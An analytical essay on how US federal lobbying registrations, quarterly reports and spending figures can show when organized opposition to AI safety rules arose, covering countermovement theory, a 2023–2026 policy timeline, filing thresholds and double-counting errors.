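# Lobbying and Political Spending Records as Evidence on When Opposition to AI Safety Policy Arose

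## What it would mean for opposition to follow AI safety's policy gains

Organized opposition to AI safety policy in the United States comes from companies, investors, advocacy groups and political committees that work to stop or weaken binding rules on advanced artificial intelligence. American law requires much of this work to be disclosed after the fact. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbyists must report their clients, issues and money every quarter, and states keep their own registers. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, report to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofits file a yearly tax return, the Form 990, which becomes public after a delay. Because all of these records are dated, researchers can use them to study when the opposition arose, and whether it was a response to AI safety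 advocates' policy gains or would have arisen anyway as AI grew into a large industry.

The AI safety side consists of groups, donors and companies that seek binding rules against severe risks from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or systems that people can no longer control. Two of its nonprofits became widely known in 2023. In a March open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In a one-sentence statement in May, the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Philanthropists supply much of the money, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a leading funder. Anthropic, a large developer, endorsed California's 2025 AI safety law.

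The accelerationist opposition is the set of groups, donors and companies that organize against AI safety rules because they want AI to develop faster or under fewer restrictions. Its most prominent investor is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen listed existential risk among the bad ideas he calls enemies in his October 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". People on this side argue that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead over China, protect big incumbents from start-ups, and burden developers who release open models and cannot control what others do with them. Many organizations that lobby on AI belong to neither camp, and some switch sides from one bill to the next. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. Classifying organizations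 by what they did about a particular measure is therefore safer than classifying them by a general allegiance.

### When countermovements form

A countermovement is organized opposition that forms in response to another movement and contests the same policies. Countermobilization is organizing or spending in response to an opponent's success or threatened success. The standard account of when countermovements form is a 1996 article by the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, "Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity". They name three conditions that promote a countermovement: the first movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and political allies are available to help the opposition.

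The account implies an order in time, mostly through its condition about success. Interests can be threatened for years before anyone organizes to defend them. A company that would have to test its models under a safety law, for example, has had that interest since it trained its first large model. Allies gain and lose office with elections. On this account, interested groups organize when they see the other side making progress. Opposition activity should therefore be low until the safety side makes progress and rise afterwards. If the opposition had already reached its full size before anyone in government took up a safety proposal, the account would be wrong for this case.

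However, "signs of success" is a low bar, since a bill clearing a committee would meet it, and perhaps so would an invitation to testify. Meyer and Staggenborg also argue that a contest in one venue draws the opposing side into it, so an AI bill in Sacramento would bring opposing lobbyists there. That helps because it predicts where opposition should appear as well as when.

The article also fits AI imperfectly because it grew out of work on conflicts such as the one over abortion, in which both sides had to build organizations and recruit members. Many opponents of AI safety rules are firms with permanent lobbying staffs. Such a firm can countermobilize by moving a few lobbyists from tax to AI, and no new organization will appear in any register.

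The closest thing to a large statistical test comes from climate politics. In *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, Furuta and Bromley (2025) assembled a list of 548 think tanks, trade associations, foundations and advocacy groups in 51 countries that work against climate action, 350 of them American. For each year from 1990 to 2018, they modelled whether a country had ever had such a group by that point. Countries with more environmental treaties in force, older environment ministries, more climate laws and more environmental associations were more likely to have had one. With the other variables at their averages, the predicted probability was about 50 percent for the countries with the strongest environmental commitments and under 20 percent for those with the weakest. Economic interest was a poor predictor. Higher emissions per head and more industrial activity did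 not make a group more likely in the main models, and countries that earned more of their income from oil were less likely to have had one.

This supports the idea that opposition grows where the other side has made gains, but it is much weaker evidence about which came first. Furuta and Bromley could not find out when older organizations took up climate politics, so they used the founding year instead. The American Petroleum Institute dates from 1919 and the Heritage Foundation from 1973, long before anyone lobbied about the climate. The study therefore gives every organization founded before 1990 a start date of 1990, so 25 of the 51 countries already have a group in the first year of the data. For those countries, the data cannot establish which came first. The list also leaves out for-profit firms, which are central to the AI case, so the weak result for economic interest does not easily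 carry over. A comparison among 160 countries also provides little evidence about what happened between two quarters in one country.

The two sides of a conflict also do not have to grow at the same rate. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) tracks twenty-six gun control groups and twenty-nine gun rights groups in the United States from 1945 to 2015. It reports significant asymmetries between the two sides, which earlier theory had assumed were roughly symmetrical. An opposition that already has money and staff may not need to expand much under pressure, so flat spending after a policy gain for AI safety would be poor evidence that its members did not care.

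### Gains, near-gains and losses

Testing any of this requires a list of policy gains that does not depend on the lobbying data. Without one, a researcher could find a jump in lobbying and then look backwards for a success that might have provoked it, and in a busy field there will always be one. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) quote a warning that the concept of political opportunity may become "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment", and the concept of "success" could become just as broad.

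A policy gain is a dated government act that the AI safety side sought. An enacted rule is the clearest kind because it is legally binding. A bill that a legislature has passed isn't binding until the governor signs it, so it counts as a near-gain. Hearings, speeches and newly introduced bills count as official attention, which is weaker still, since a senator can hold a hearing to praise an industry. The table applies these distinctions to the main events from 2023 to 2026.

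| Date | Event | Kind of act | For the safety side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Enacted rule | Gain |
| February 2024 | A California senator introduces SB 1047 | Official attention | Near-gain, at its weakest |
| August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 | Passed bill | Near-gain |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Veto | Loss |
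| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Repeal | Loss |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | Passed bill | Near-gain |
| July 2025 | The US Senate strikes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Defeat of preemption | Gain, defensive |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Enacted rule | Gain |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Executive order | Loss |
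| December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act | Enacted rule | Gain |
| July 2026 | Illinois adopts SB 315 | State law | Gain |
| September 2026 | Trump and six technology companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Near-gain |

Several of these marks are debatable. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, as the safety side had wanted, but most of it dealt with discrimination, jobs, immigration and the government's own use of AI. A company that began lobbying on the order may have cared only about those parts. The Senate's vote of July 2025 blocked preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws, but it created no rule, so the safety side gained only by avoiding a defeat. The Associated Press reported in September 2026, in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'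 AI development", that the White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Safety advocates have asked for such measures, but they wanted them required by law.

SB 1047 is the hardest case to classify. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have exposed them to lawsuits by the state's attorney general, but it never took effect. If only enacted rules count as gains, it is correct that the lobbying over SB 1047 responded to no gain, but that description plainly leaves out what happened.

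### Which date starts the clock

The verdict on timing depends heavily on which event one takes as the first success. There are three serious candidates: the public statements on AI risk in the spring of 2023, the executive order of October 2023, and the first state law aimed at severe risks from advanced AI, which is SB 53 of September 2025. (Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, but its subject was discrimination by automated systems.)

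Whether a company's lobbying followed AI safety's policy gains depends on which event counts as the first gain. Suppose a software company first reports lobbying on AI in the third quarter of 2023, which runs from July to September. If the first gain was the spring statements, the company began lobbying within months of it and looks like a clear case of countermobilization. If it was Biden's order, the company began at least a few weeks too early to be responding to it, and if it was SB 53, two years too early. Andreessen's manifesto raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because he published it some months after the extinction statement but about two weeks before Biden signed the order.

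The spring statements could serve as the starting point because Meyer and Staggenborg ask only for signs of success, and two statements that drew worldwide coverage, one of them signed by the heads of the leading laboratories, were surely a sign. But no government took any action through them. If a press release can count as a success, then the safety side has succeeded in some way every year since its founding, and no evidence could disprove the account. The executive order is a better starting point for enacted gains because it was binding, had a date, and gave opponents a practical reason to care about it. But it was the work of one president, and the next one revoked it on his first day. People who think of policy as statute will reasonably prefer SB 53.

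It is sensible to test whether each finding holds under all three start dates. A claim that holds only with the May 2023 date is about public argument and should not be presented as a claim about law.

### Five explanations and the patterns they predict

If opponents react to policy gains, they should do little before a gain and much more within a quarter or two of it. The increase should come from the organizations the rule would bind. Their reports should name the measure, and they should lobby in the capital where it is being decided. Losses are as informative as gains. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump revoked the 2023 order, opponents of this kind would have had less to oppose, so their spending should have fallen or at least stopped rising.

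If commercial growth were the cause instead, lobbying should climb fairly steadily from early 2023, in line with revenue and investment. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the companies that sell AI have since become more numerous and far larger. Large companies lobby on taxes, chips, visas, copyright and government contracts whether or not anyone threatens them with a safety law. Safety bills should therefore make up a modest share of the subjects in the reports, and a veto in California should not affect the trend. A steady climb is hard to interpret, though, as Furuta and Bromley's study shows. One of their strongest predictors is the number of countries that already have a counter-climate group, which they read as a sign that the movement spreads as it gains legitimacy. That number has a correlation of 0.99 with time, so almost anything else that rose steadily over those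 years would have been as strong a predictor.

Government attention of any kind could also increase lobbying. By the time Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, any organization with a stake in AI had reason to follow Congress, whether it wanted rules, research money or to be left alone. If so, supporters and opponents of safety rules should become more active in the same quarters, and a proposal to deregulate should draw as many new lobbying clients as a proposal to regulate. The failed moratorium on state AI laws should therefore have drawn as many as SB 1047 did. A pure reaction to safety gains would not produce that result, so comparing the two proposals can help distinguish the explanations.

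Another possibility is that people organize when they expect to win. Trump took office in January 2025 with allies from the technology industry around him. If the arrival of a political ally was the trigger, opposition activity should rise from about that date, while the safety side was losing, and much of it should press for preemption rather than oppose a bill. This account overlaps with Meyer and Staggenborg's, which includes allies among its conditions, but the two differ on whether a safety success has to come first.

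Research on other conflicts does not settle how much an ally in office matters. Tarrow and Meyer (2018), in *CHALLENGES OF THE ANTI-TRUMP MOVEMENT*, treat the protests against Trump's first presidency as a countermovement that mobilized after an enemy took power. They ask whether the threat he posed or the opening he gave a dormant progressive movement drove the mobilization. The two are hard to separate even when the date of the trigger is undisputed. Furuta and Bromley tested whether countries with right-wing or populist leaders were more likely to have counter-climate groups and found no significant relation, though with a smaller sample than in their main models.

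Finally, relabelling would mean that little changed except the wording. Lobbyists describe their subjects in free text, so a client that worked on "automated decision systems" in 2022 can call the same work "artificial intelligence" a year later. If many clients did this, the number mentioning AI would rise sharply, but their total spending and number of lobbyists would barely change, and few of them would be new to lobbying. Counting mentions is therefore not enough to tell relabelling from countermobilization, because both can produce the same jump.

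In 2023 most of these patterns coincide. ChatGPT was a few months old, the statements on AI risk came in the spring, Congress held hearings, Biden signed his order in October, and "AI" became a fashionable label for much existing software. A jump in lobbying that year is compatible with every explanation except the arrival of an ally. The months after September 2024 are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations. Between Newsom's veto and the spring of 2025, the safety side lost twice, the industry kept growing, and an ally of the industry took office. If opposition kept growing over those months, that would be evidence against the explanation that it simply reacted to safety's gains. The evidence would not be decisive, because legislators in Sacramento and Albany had new bills under way by the spring. Formal statistical tests can go further, but they are also limited by how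 close together these events happened.

A fall in one record can also mislead. Tarrow and Meyer cite a count in which attendance at political events in July 2018 was the lowest since the previous December. The people who made the count noted that campaign rallies were replacing protests. Protest attendance alone would have suggested that the movement was declining, four months before it helped the Democrats gain forty House seats. Opponents of AI safety rules can likewise move money from lobbying to elections, and flat lobbying spending would then reflect a change of method.

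### Coming after a gain, and coming before it

Opposition rising after each policy gain would fit the reaction account, but it would not show that the gains caused the opposition. Both could have a common cause. ChatGPT alarmed the people who wanted rules and enriched the people who would have to follow them, so it could have produced both the 2023 order and a larger AI lobby, even if the order had no effect on the lobby. The lobby would grow after the order if officials acted faster than companies adjusted their budgets.

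Better evidence would come from comparing organizations that a rule binds with similar ones that it does not. If developers above SB 53's size threshold increased their lobbying in California and those just below it did not, industry growth would be a poor explanation for the difference. Direct testimony about motive also helps, such as a filing that names the bill or a founding announcement that identifies the law its donors want to defeat. Furuta and Bromley cite Friends of Science, a Canadian group whose founders said in 2002 that they meant to challenge the science behind the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. However, founders may name a popular enemy to raise money for something they wanted to do anyway.

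Anticipation causes the opposite problem, because opposition provoked by an expected policy gain will often predate the gain. Lobbyists are paid to act before a vote, and they achieve most of what they can while a bill is still open to amendment. Opponents of SB 1047, for example, could usefully act from February to September 2024, and all but the last month of that period came before or during the legislature's final votes. A researcher who counts only opposition after enactment as a reaction would take the earlier opposition as proof that it arose independently. Opponents who succeed early also prevent the gain from being enacted, so the strongest reactions may leave no enacted rule to measure them against.

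The reaction account can't be tested if lobbying in anticipation of a law counts as a reaction to it, because lobbying at any date would then fit the account. To make it testable, the researcher can require a public event that made the gain foreseeable, such as the introduction of a bill, and can decide before looking at the data how far ahead of the gain lobbying may start and still count as a reaction. The lobbying should also mention the measure. Activity that began before any such event, or that never mentions safety rules, then counts as evidence for one of the other explanations.

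Even with those limits, some cases remain ambiguous. American companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, a year after the creation of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Furuta and Bromley treat the coalition as the point at which the counter-climate movement gained traction. The panel assesses science and has no power to regulate, so the coalition was either reacting to official attention or anticipating the treaties that came later. Its founding date fits both explanations. The campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws is ambiguous in the same way. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, when no state yet had a law in force against severe risks from advanced AI. Its supporters may have wanted to act before another bill came as close to becoming law as SB 1047, which fell one signature short, or they may equally have seen an opportunity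 in a friendly president and a budget bill that was bound to pass.

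## How a federal lobbying report is made and what it leaves out

The rules for registering lobbyists set the dates in the record, so they partly determine whether opposition seems to come before or after a policy gain. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House explain these rules in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). Suppose the board of the Prairie AI Council, an invented trade group of small AI developers, decides on 12 January 2026 to fight a federal AI safety bill.

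### From the decision to the first report

The board plans to rely mostly on advertising. On 9 March the council's policy director, who spends a quarter of her time on the bill, phones a senator's aide to object to it. She doesn't expect to call again. Although she is paid to make the call, the council does not have to register, because a single contact does not make her a lobbyist under the Act. The Act counts a person as a lobbyist only if she is paid for the work, makes more than one lobbying contact for the client, and spends at least 20 percent of her time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. The 20 percent includes research and planning for the contacts.

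Registration also has a money threshold. An organization with its own lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. These figures took effect in January 2025 and change with consumer prices every four years.

On 1 July, with the bill moving, the director calls the aide again. This second contact makes her a lobbyist, and because the council spends about $30,000 a quarter on this work, it has 45 days to register. The Secretary and the Clerk count the 45 days from the second contact, or from the day an organization hires someone to make more than one contact, whichever is earlier. The statute, which Congress.wiki reproduces, refers to a lobbyist's first contact, but nobody meets the definition of a lobbyist until the second. The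 council's deadline is 14 August if the days are counted as the Secretary and the Clerk count them in most of their examples. Its first quarterly report is due 20 days after the quarter ends.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 January | The board decides to fight the bill | Nothing |
| 9 March | The director makes her first call | Nothing |
| 1 July | She makes her second call | Nothing yet |
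| 14 August | The council registers on the last day | A registration with an effective date of 1 July |
| 20 October | The council files its first quarterly report | Its issues, its lobbyists and one spending total |

The record shows the council's lobbying starting in the third quarter, although its board decided to act in the first. The effective date is 170 days after the decision, and the first spending figure appears more than nine months after it. If a Senate committee had approved the bill in May, the council would look like a clear case of countermobilization, even though its board had decided four months before the vote.

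Researchers should therefore use the effective date on the registration, not the filing date. For example, the lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid gave 17 December 2025 as the effective date on its *Lobbying Registration* for Anthropic, but could lawfully have filed the form weeks later. Even the effective date marks only the hiring of a lobbyist or a second contact, and the decision to hire or make contact usually comes earlier.

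Because of this lag, an organization that registered after a policy gain may have decided to act before or after it. One that registered before the gain had already mobilized by then, though it may have seen the gain coming. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Andreessen Horowitz registered for the first time in the third quarter of 2023 and spent $120,000 that quarter on issues that included AI. The firm therefore decided to lobby before Biden signed his AI executive order in October, though it may have anticipated the order.

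The lag is much shorter for companies that already have lobbyists. A company with a standing registration that first contacts Congress about a bill on 30 June has to list the bill by 20 July. Established companies can therefore seem to react sooner than new groups that reached a position on the same day. Quarterly reports also do not give the dates of individual contacts. A report for the last quarter of 2023 covers four weeks before Biden's order and two months after it, so it cannot show whether a conversation took place before or after the order.

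### What a report contains

An outside lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, while an organization with its own lobbyists files one report for all its in-house work. For each general issue code, such as taxes, trade or defense, the filer describes the specific issues in free text, lists the chambers of Congress and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and names the lobbyists who worked on that area. On the *Lobbying Report* form, firms complete only the income line, reporting what the client paid them, and organizations complete only the expenses line, reporting what they spent on lobbying.

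The dollar amount in a lobbying report is a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. For amounts below $5,000, the filer only ticks a box. Small changes in small totals therefore mean very little. The Lobbying Disclosure Act has no special record-keeping rules. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House review the filings and can ask for corrections, but only the US Attorney in Washington can enforce the law, with fines of up to $200,000.

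Artificial intelligence has no issue code, so filers choose another code and mention AI in the free text, as Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) explain in *Generative Influence*. Their study for the advocacy group Public Citizen searched House filings from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and related terms such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". Every count of AI lobbying relies on a search like this, so the count depends on the terms chosen. Public Citizen's 2024 study did not search for data centers, so the newer study has higher figures for the same years.

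Searches like these also return many filings unrelated to severe risks. Axios reported that in the third quarter of 2023, the retirees' organization AARP lobbied on age discrimination in hiring through AI, and the Recording Industry Association of America lobbied on the use of AI in creative work. The major sports leagues and Coca-Cola also mentioned AI. All of them count as AI lobbying clients, and so would the Prairie AI Council.

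Filers must give the number of any bill they lobby on and describe the issue well enough for a reader to understand it without looking the bill up. The level of detail varies even within one report. According to Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks filings, Nvidia's report for the last quarter of 2025 named the Chip Security Act and gave its bill numbers. Another entry read "Issues related to artificial intelligence, quantum computing, and energy", with a note that no specific legislation was pending. Only the first entry could help date a response to a bill.

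### What a report does not record

The form has no field for whether the client supported or opposed a bill, or for how much it spent on each issue. A filer may state a position in the free text, but no rule requires it.

The more serious problem for measuring opposition is that the report doesn't state the filer's position. OpenAI lobbied on ways of overseeing AI safety in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The entry would look the same whether OpenAI had asked for strong oversight, weak oversight, or federal oversight in place of state laws. Anthropic's filing included the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, but Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53, so a developer that lobbies on a safety measure doesn't necessarily oppose it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos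 com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also says that telling support from opposition requires public statements or documents about the particular bill.

Anyone who publishes a figure for AI lobbying spending must decide how much to count from filings that also cover other issues. Anthropic's lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, for example, covered AI in education, data centers, export controls and federal standards, among other things, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The company reported a single total of about $1 million. Congress.wiki divides the money in such filings evenly among the issues. If a $1.2 million report lists twelve issues and one is a safety bill, that method assigns $100,000 to the bill, while counting the whole filing assigns it $1.2 million. The true amount could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost the full $1.2 million. Bloomberg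 Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million, a figure that also depends on a judgment about which money to count.

### Two definitions of spending

Organizations with their own lobbyists can choose how to define their lobbying expenses. Under Method A, which uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definition, they count the cost of lobbying Congress and certain executive officials. They can instead report the figure they calculate for the Internal Revenue Service, using Method B if they are charities or Method C if they are businesses or trade associations.

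The tax definition also includes state lobbying and grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact officials, but it covers fewer executive-branch officials. An organization that chooses it must use it for the whole calendar year and may not subtract state or grassroots spending. A Method C company that fought a bill in Sacramento would therefore include that cost in its federal total, which could rise in the quarter of a California vote even if its lobbyists in Washington did nothing new.

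Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that Nvidia used the tax definition in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the Act's. Each company's figures are comparable over time as long as it keeps the same method. A ranking of the three is less reliable because part of Nvidia's total may be for state lobbying.

### How the same money gets counted twice

The Secretary and the Clerk require an organization with its own lobbyists to include payments to outside lobbying firms in its reported expenses, even though those firms report the same money as income. If a company spends $150,000 on its own staff and $100,000 on a firm, it should report $250,000 and the firm should report $100,000. Adding the two reports gives $350,000, although the company spent only $250,000. Trade association dues create the same overlap, because a member has to report the share of its dues that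 pays for lobbying and the association also reports its own spending.

Data sites make it easy to mistake one filing for a company's total lobbying. Quiver Quantitative announced $80,000 of Nvidia lobbying for the third quarter of 2025, but Nvidia itself reported $1.9 million for that quarter. The smaller filing almost certainly came from an outside firm. Congress.wiki lists four filings for Nvidia by the Nickles Group totaling $320,000, an average of $80,000 each.

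The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, seems to have made this error in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second. The companies' own reports add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae noticed the difference and attributed it to the two accounting methods. The methods can't explain it, because they affect only what each company includes in its total, and the sum of the three filed totals is the same for everyone.

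Comparing two quarters makes the cause clearer. The table's second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and POGO's second-quarter total is calculated from the 23 percent rise.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own report | $1.20 million | $1.53 million | +28% |
| Anthropic's own report | $1.97 million | $2.11 million | +7% |
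| Nvidia's own report | $1.25 million | $2.15 million | +72% |
| Sum of the three reports | $4.42 million | $5.79 million | +31% |
| POGO's total | about $6.1 million | about $7.5 million | +23% |
| Difference | about $1.7 million | about $1.7 million | |

POGO's total is about $1.7 million higher than the companies' own in both quarters. Fees to outside lobbying firms would produce such a steady difference, since many clients pay these firms fixed retainers. Nvidia's figures fit this explanation. Its own reports for the first nine months of 2026 add up to about $4.7 million, while Infobae gives $6.04 million, or about $450,000 more per quarter. Infobae also reports that Nvidia's spending grew 53.5 percent from the second quarter to the third, while the company's own reports show 72 percent. Adding $450,000 to each quarter lowers that growth to 53 percent.

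Nvidia and Anthropic both used outside lobbying firms with fees to report in 2025. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, named Tiber Creek, Brownstein and BGR among Nvidia's firms. For Anthropic, it named Aquia, Tower 19 and Continental Strategy, and found that Continental Strategy had brought in $180,000 since May of that year.

The most likely explanation is therefore that POGO added the outside firms' income to the companies' own totals, which already included it. This is an inference from the figures, and adding up the firms' reports for the same quarter would test it. If it is right, $5.8 million is the better estimate, and the total rose 31 percent over the quarter, faster than POGO reported.

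Double counting can also create a false jump when a company starts its own lobbying office. Suppose a company pays an outside firm $100,000 a quarter, then hires its own lobbyist for another $50,000 and files its first in-house report, for the full $150,000. Its spending has risen by half, but the total across all filings rises from $100,000 to $250,000. Young AI companies tend to open such offices as they grow, so this error makes their lobbying appear to grow more suddenly than it did. Researchers can avoid it by using an organization's own report wherever one exists and adding up the outside firms' reports only where it doesn't.

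### What never reaches the record

A lot of influence falls below the registration thresholds. In one example from the Secretary and the Clerk, a law firm has two lawyers working for a client. One talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 percent of his time on it but never talks to an official. Neither legally counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not register, no matter how much the client pays. A strategist who plans a campaign against a safety bill and advises the lobbyists can stay out of the register in the same way. If the client has its own lobbyists, it must include his fee in its reported total but doesn't have to name him.

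Contacts with members of Congress, their staff, White House staff and senior political appointees count as lobbying contacts, but contacts with most career officials do not. A company could therefore spend months talking to the civil servants who draft technical guidance on AI testing without making a lobbying contact. Tanglis and O'Grady describe a similar gap at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, where data center companies use a consultation process that does not appear in lobbying reports. Axios reported that the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, did not plan to lobby.

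Public campaigns are probably the largest omission by dollar amount. Under Method A, an organization counts the cost of planning a campaign that supports its lobbying but not the fees for placing the advertisements. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Build American AI, a group affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. That is more than even POGO's figure for three companies' lobbying in a quarter.

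Companies can also lobby through coalitions, in which case filings list the coalition as the client instead of its members. A coalition generally has to disclose a member only if that member pays more than $5,000 toward the lobbying in a quarter and helps direct it. Even then, the coalition can often give the address of a web page that lists its members instead of naming them in the filing. A company can therefore help pay for lobbying against a bill without being named in any filing that mentions the bill.

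Vague descriptions also hide some lobbying from searches. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a client that writes "energy infrastructure" may well be lobbying on data centers, but they could not count such clients without also counting those lobbying on pipelines and power lines. Federal reports also leave out state lobbying, such as that over SB 1047, except when a Method B or C filer includes its cost in a single total. Some state registers, unlike the federal one, record positions.

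## How many organizations lobbied on AI, 2020 to 2025

The number of organizations that reported lobbying the federal government on AI barely changed from 2020 to 2022. It doubled or nearly tripled in 2023, depending on the count. The steep part of the rise began that spring, and about two-thirds of it came before Biden signed his executive order at the end of October.

One of the two main counts comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. It appears in *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* and in later articles that use OpenSecrets data. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, OpenSecrets searched lobbying reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". It counts the organizations that lobbyists filed those reports for. Tanglis and O'Grady produced the other count for Public Citizen, and their search also covers data centers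 and autonomous vehicles. They counted clients, individual lobbyists, and lobbyist-client pairs. A lobbyist who works on AI for five clients adds one to the number of lobbyists and five to the number of pairs.

| Year | Organizations (OpenSecrets) | Clients (Public Citizen) | Lobbyists (Public Citizen) | Lobbyist-client pairs (Public Citizen) | AI lobbyists as a share of all federal lobbyists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
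| 2020 | about 148 | 315 | 1,311 | 1,669 | 11% |
| 2021 | – | 283 | 1,269 | 1,617 | 10% |
| 2022 | 158 | 304 | 1,332 | 1,672 | 11% |
| 2023 | 451 to 460 | 594 | 2,210 | 3,555 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 821 | 3,101 | 4,792 | 24% |
| 2025 | 774 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 6,110 | 26% |

The figures in the OpenSecrets column come from several outlets. Tech Newsday's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions about AI* (2024) gives 158 organizations for 2022 and over 450 for 2023. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives the 2024 figure. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, a reprint of an OpenSecrets article, gives the 2025 figure and reports a 423 percent increase since 2020, which implies about 148 organizations in 2020. Exact counts for 2023 range from 451, in a TIME article that the forum user Espiritdescali reposted,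 to 460, in *AI Lobby Expands*. The 2023 total probably rose gradually as lobbyists filed late or amended reports.

In Public Citizen's data, the number of AI clients rose 237 percent from 2022 to 2025 and the number of client-lobbyist pairs rose 265 percent, so the average client went from 5.5 AI lobbyists to 6.0. Nearly all the growth came from more organizations lobbying on AI. The average lobbyist also served more AI clients, 1.7 in 2025 compared with 1.3 in 2022. The total number of federal lobbyists on all subjects grew by only 8 percent over the same period.

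### Why the two counts differ

Public Citizen found 146 more clients than OpenSecrets in 2022 and 143 more in 2023, using OpenSecrets' figure of 451 for 2023. The increase from 2022 to 2023 was therefore almost the same in both counts, at 290 for Public Citizen and 293 for OpenSecrets. In percentage terms, Public Citizen's count rose 95 percent and OpenSecrets' rose 185 percent, because Public Citizen started from a base nearly twice as large. Its data presumably included companies that lobbied on self-driving cars or facial recognition well before ChatGPT. OpenSecrets' percentage is therefore the better measure of how quickly organizations began to use the words "artificial intelligence", while Public Citizen's is better for the wider field.

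By 2025 the difference had grown to 250 clients. Data centers account for some of that, since the number of lobbyists who mentioned them rose from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025. But Tanglis and O'Grady report that 90 percent of the lobbyists they counted in 2025 had mentioned AI itself. If the same was true of clients, the additional subjects would explain only about 100 of the 250. Tanglis and O'Grady also counted subsidiaries' lobbying under their parent companies, such as Waymo's under Google and Red Hat's under IBM, but this makes Public Citizen's count smaller, so it can't explain the difference. The rest must come from how the two groups match and clean the filings.

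Combining a starting figure from one series with an end figure from the other therefore misstates growth. An increase from OpenSecrets' 158 organizations in 2022 to Public Citizen's 1,024 clients in 2025 would be 548 percent, whereas OpenSecrets' own figures give 390 percent and Public Citizen's give 237 percent.

Public Citizen's figures also changed between its two studies. In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, Cheng and Tanglis (2024) searched only for "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" and "facial recognition", and then removed false matches. They found 272 clients in 2022 and 566 in 2023, compared with 304 and 594 in the newer study, so the increase was 108 percent in the older study and 95 percent in the newer one. The older study also starts a year earlier, with 270 clients in 2019, and the number stayed between 262 and 297 through 2022, before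 the 2023 increase.

### When the rise began

OpenSecrets counted 129 organizations that lobbied on AI in the first quarter of 2023, 235 in the second and 323 in the third. A separate count for Politico, reported in *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (Izaguirre, 2023), found nearly 140 in the first quarter. The two first-quarter figures are close enough to suggest that neither count is badly wrong.

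The 129 organizations in the first quarter of 2023 don't stand out much from the 158 in all of 2022. An annual total includes every organization that mentioned AI in any of the four quarters, so it is normally higher than the count for a single quarter, and a year like 2022 could have had a quarter with close to 129. Izaguirre found over 30 organizations that had first mentioned AI in the first quarter of 2023 or the quarter before, but some of them probably only replaced others that had stopped. Cheng and Tanglis cite an OpenSecrets finding that more than 330 of the organizations in the 2023 data had not lobbied on AI in 2022. That leaves about 120 that had, so roughly 40 of the 158 organizations from 2022 dropped out.

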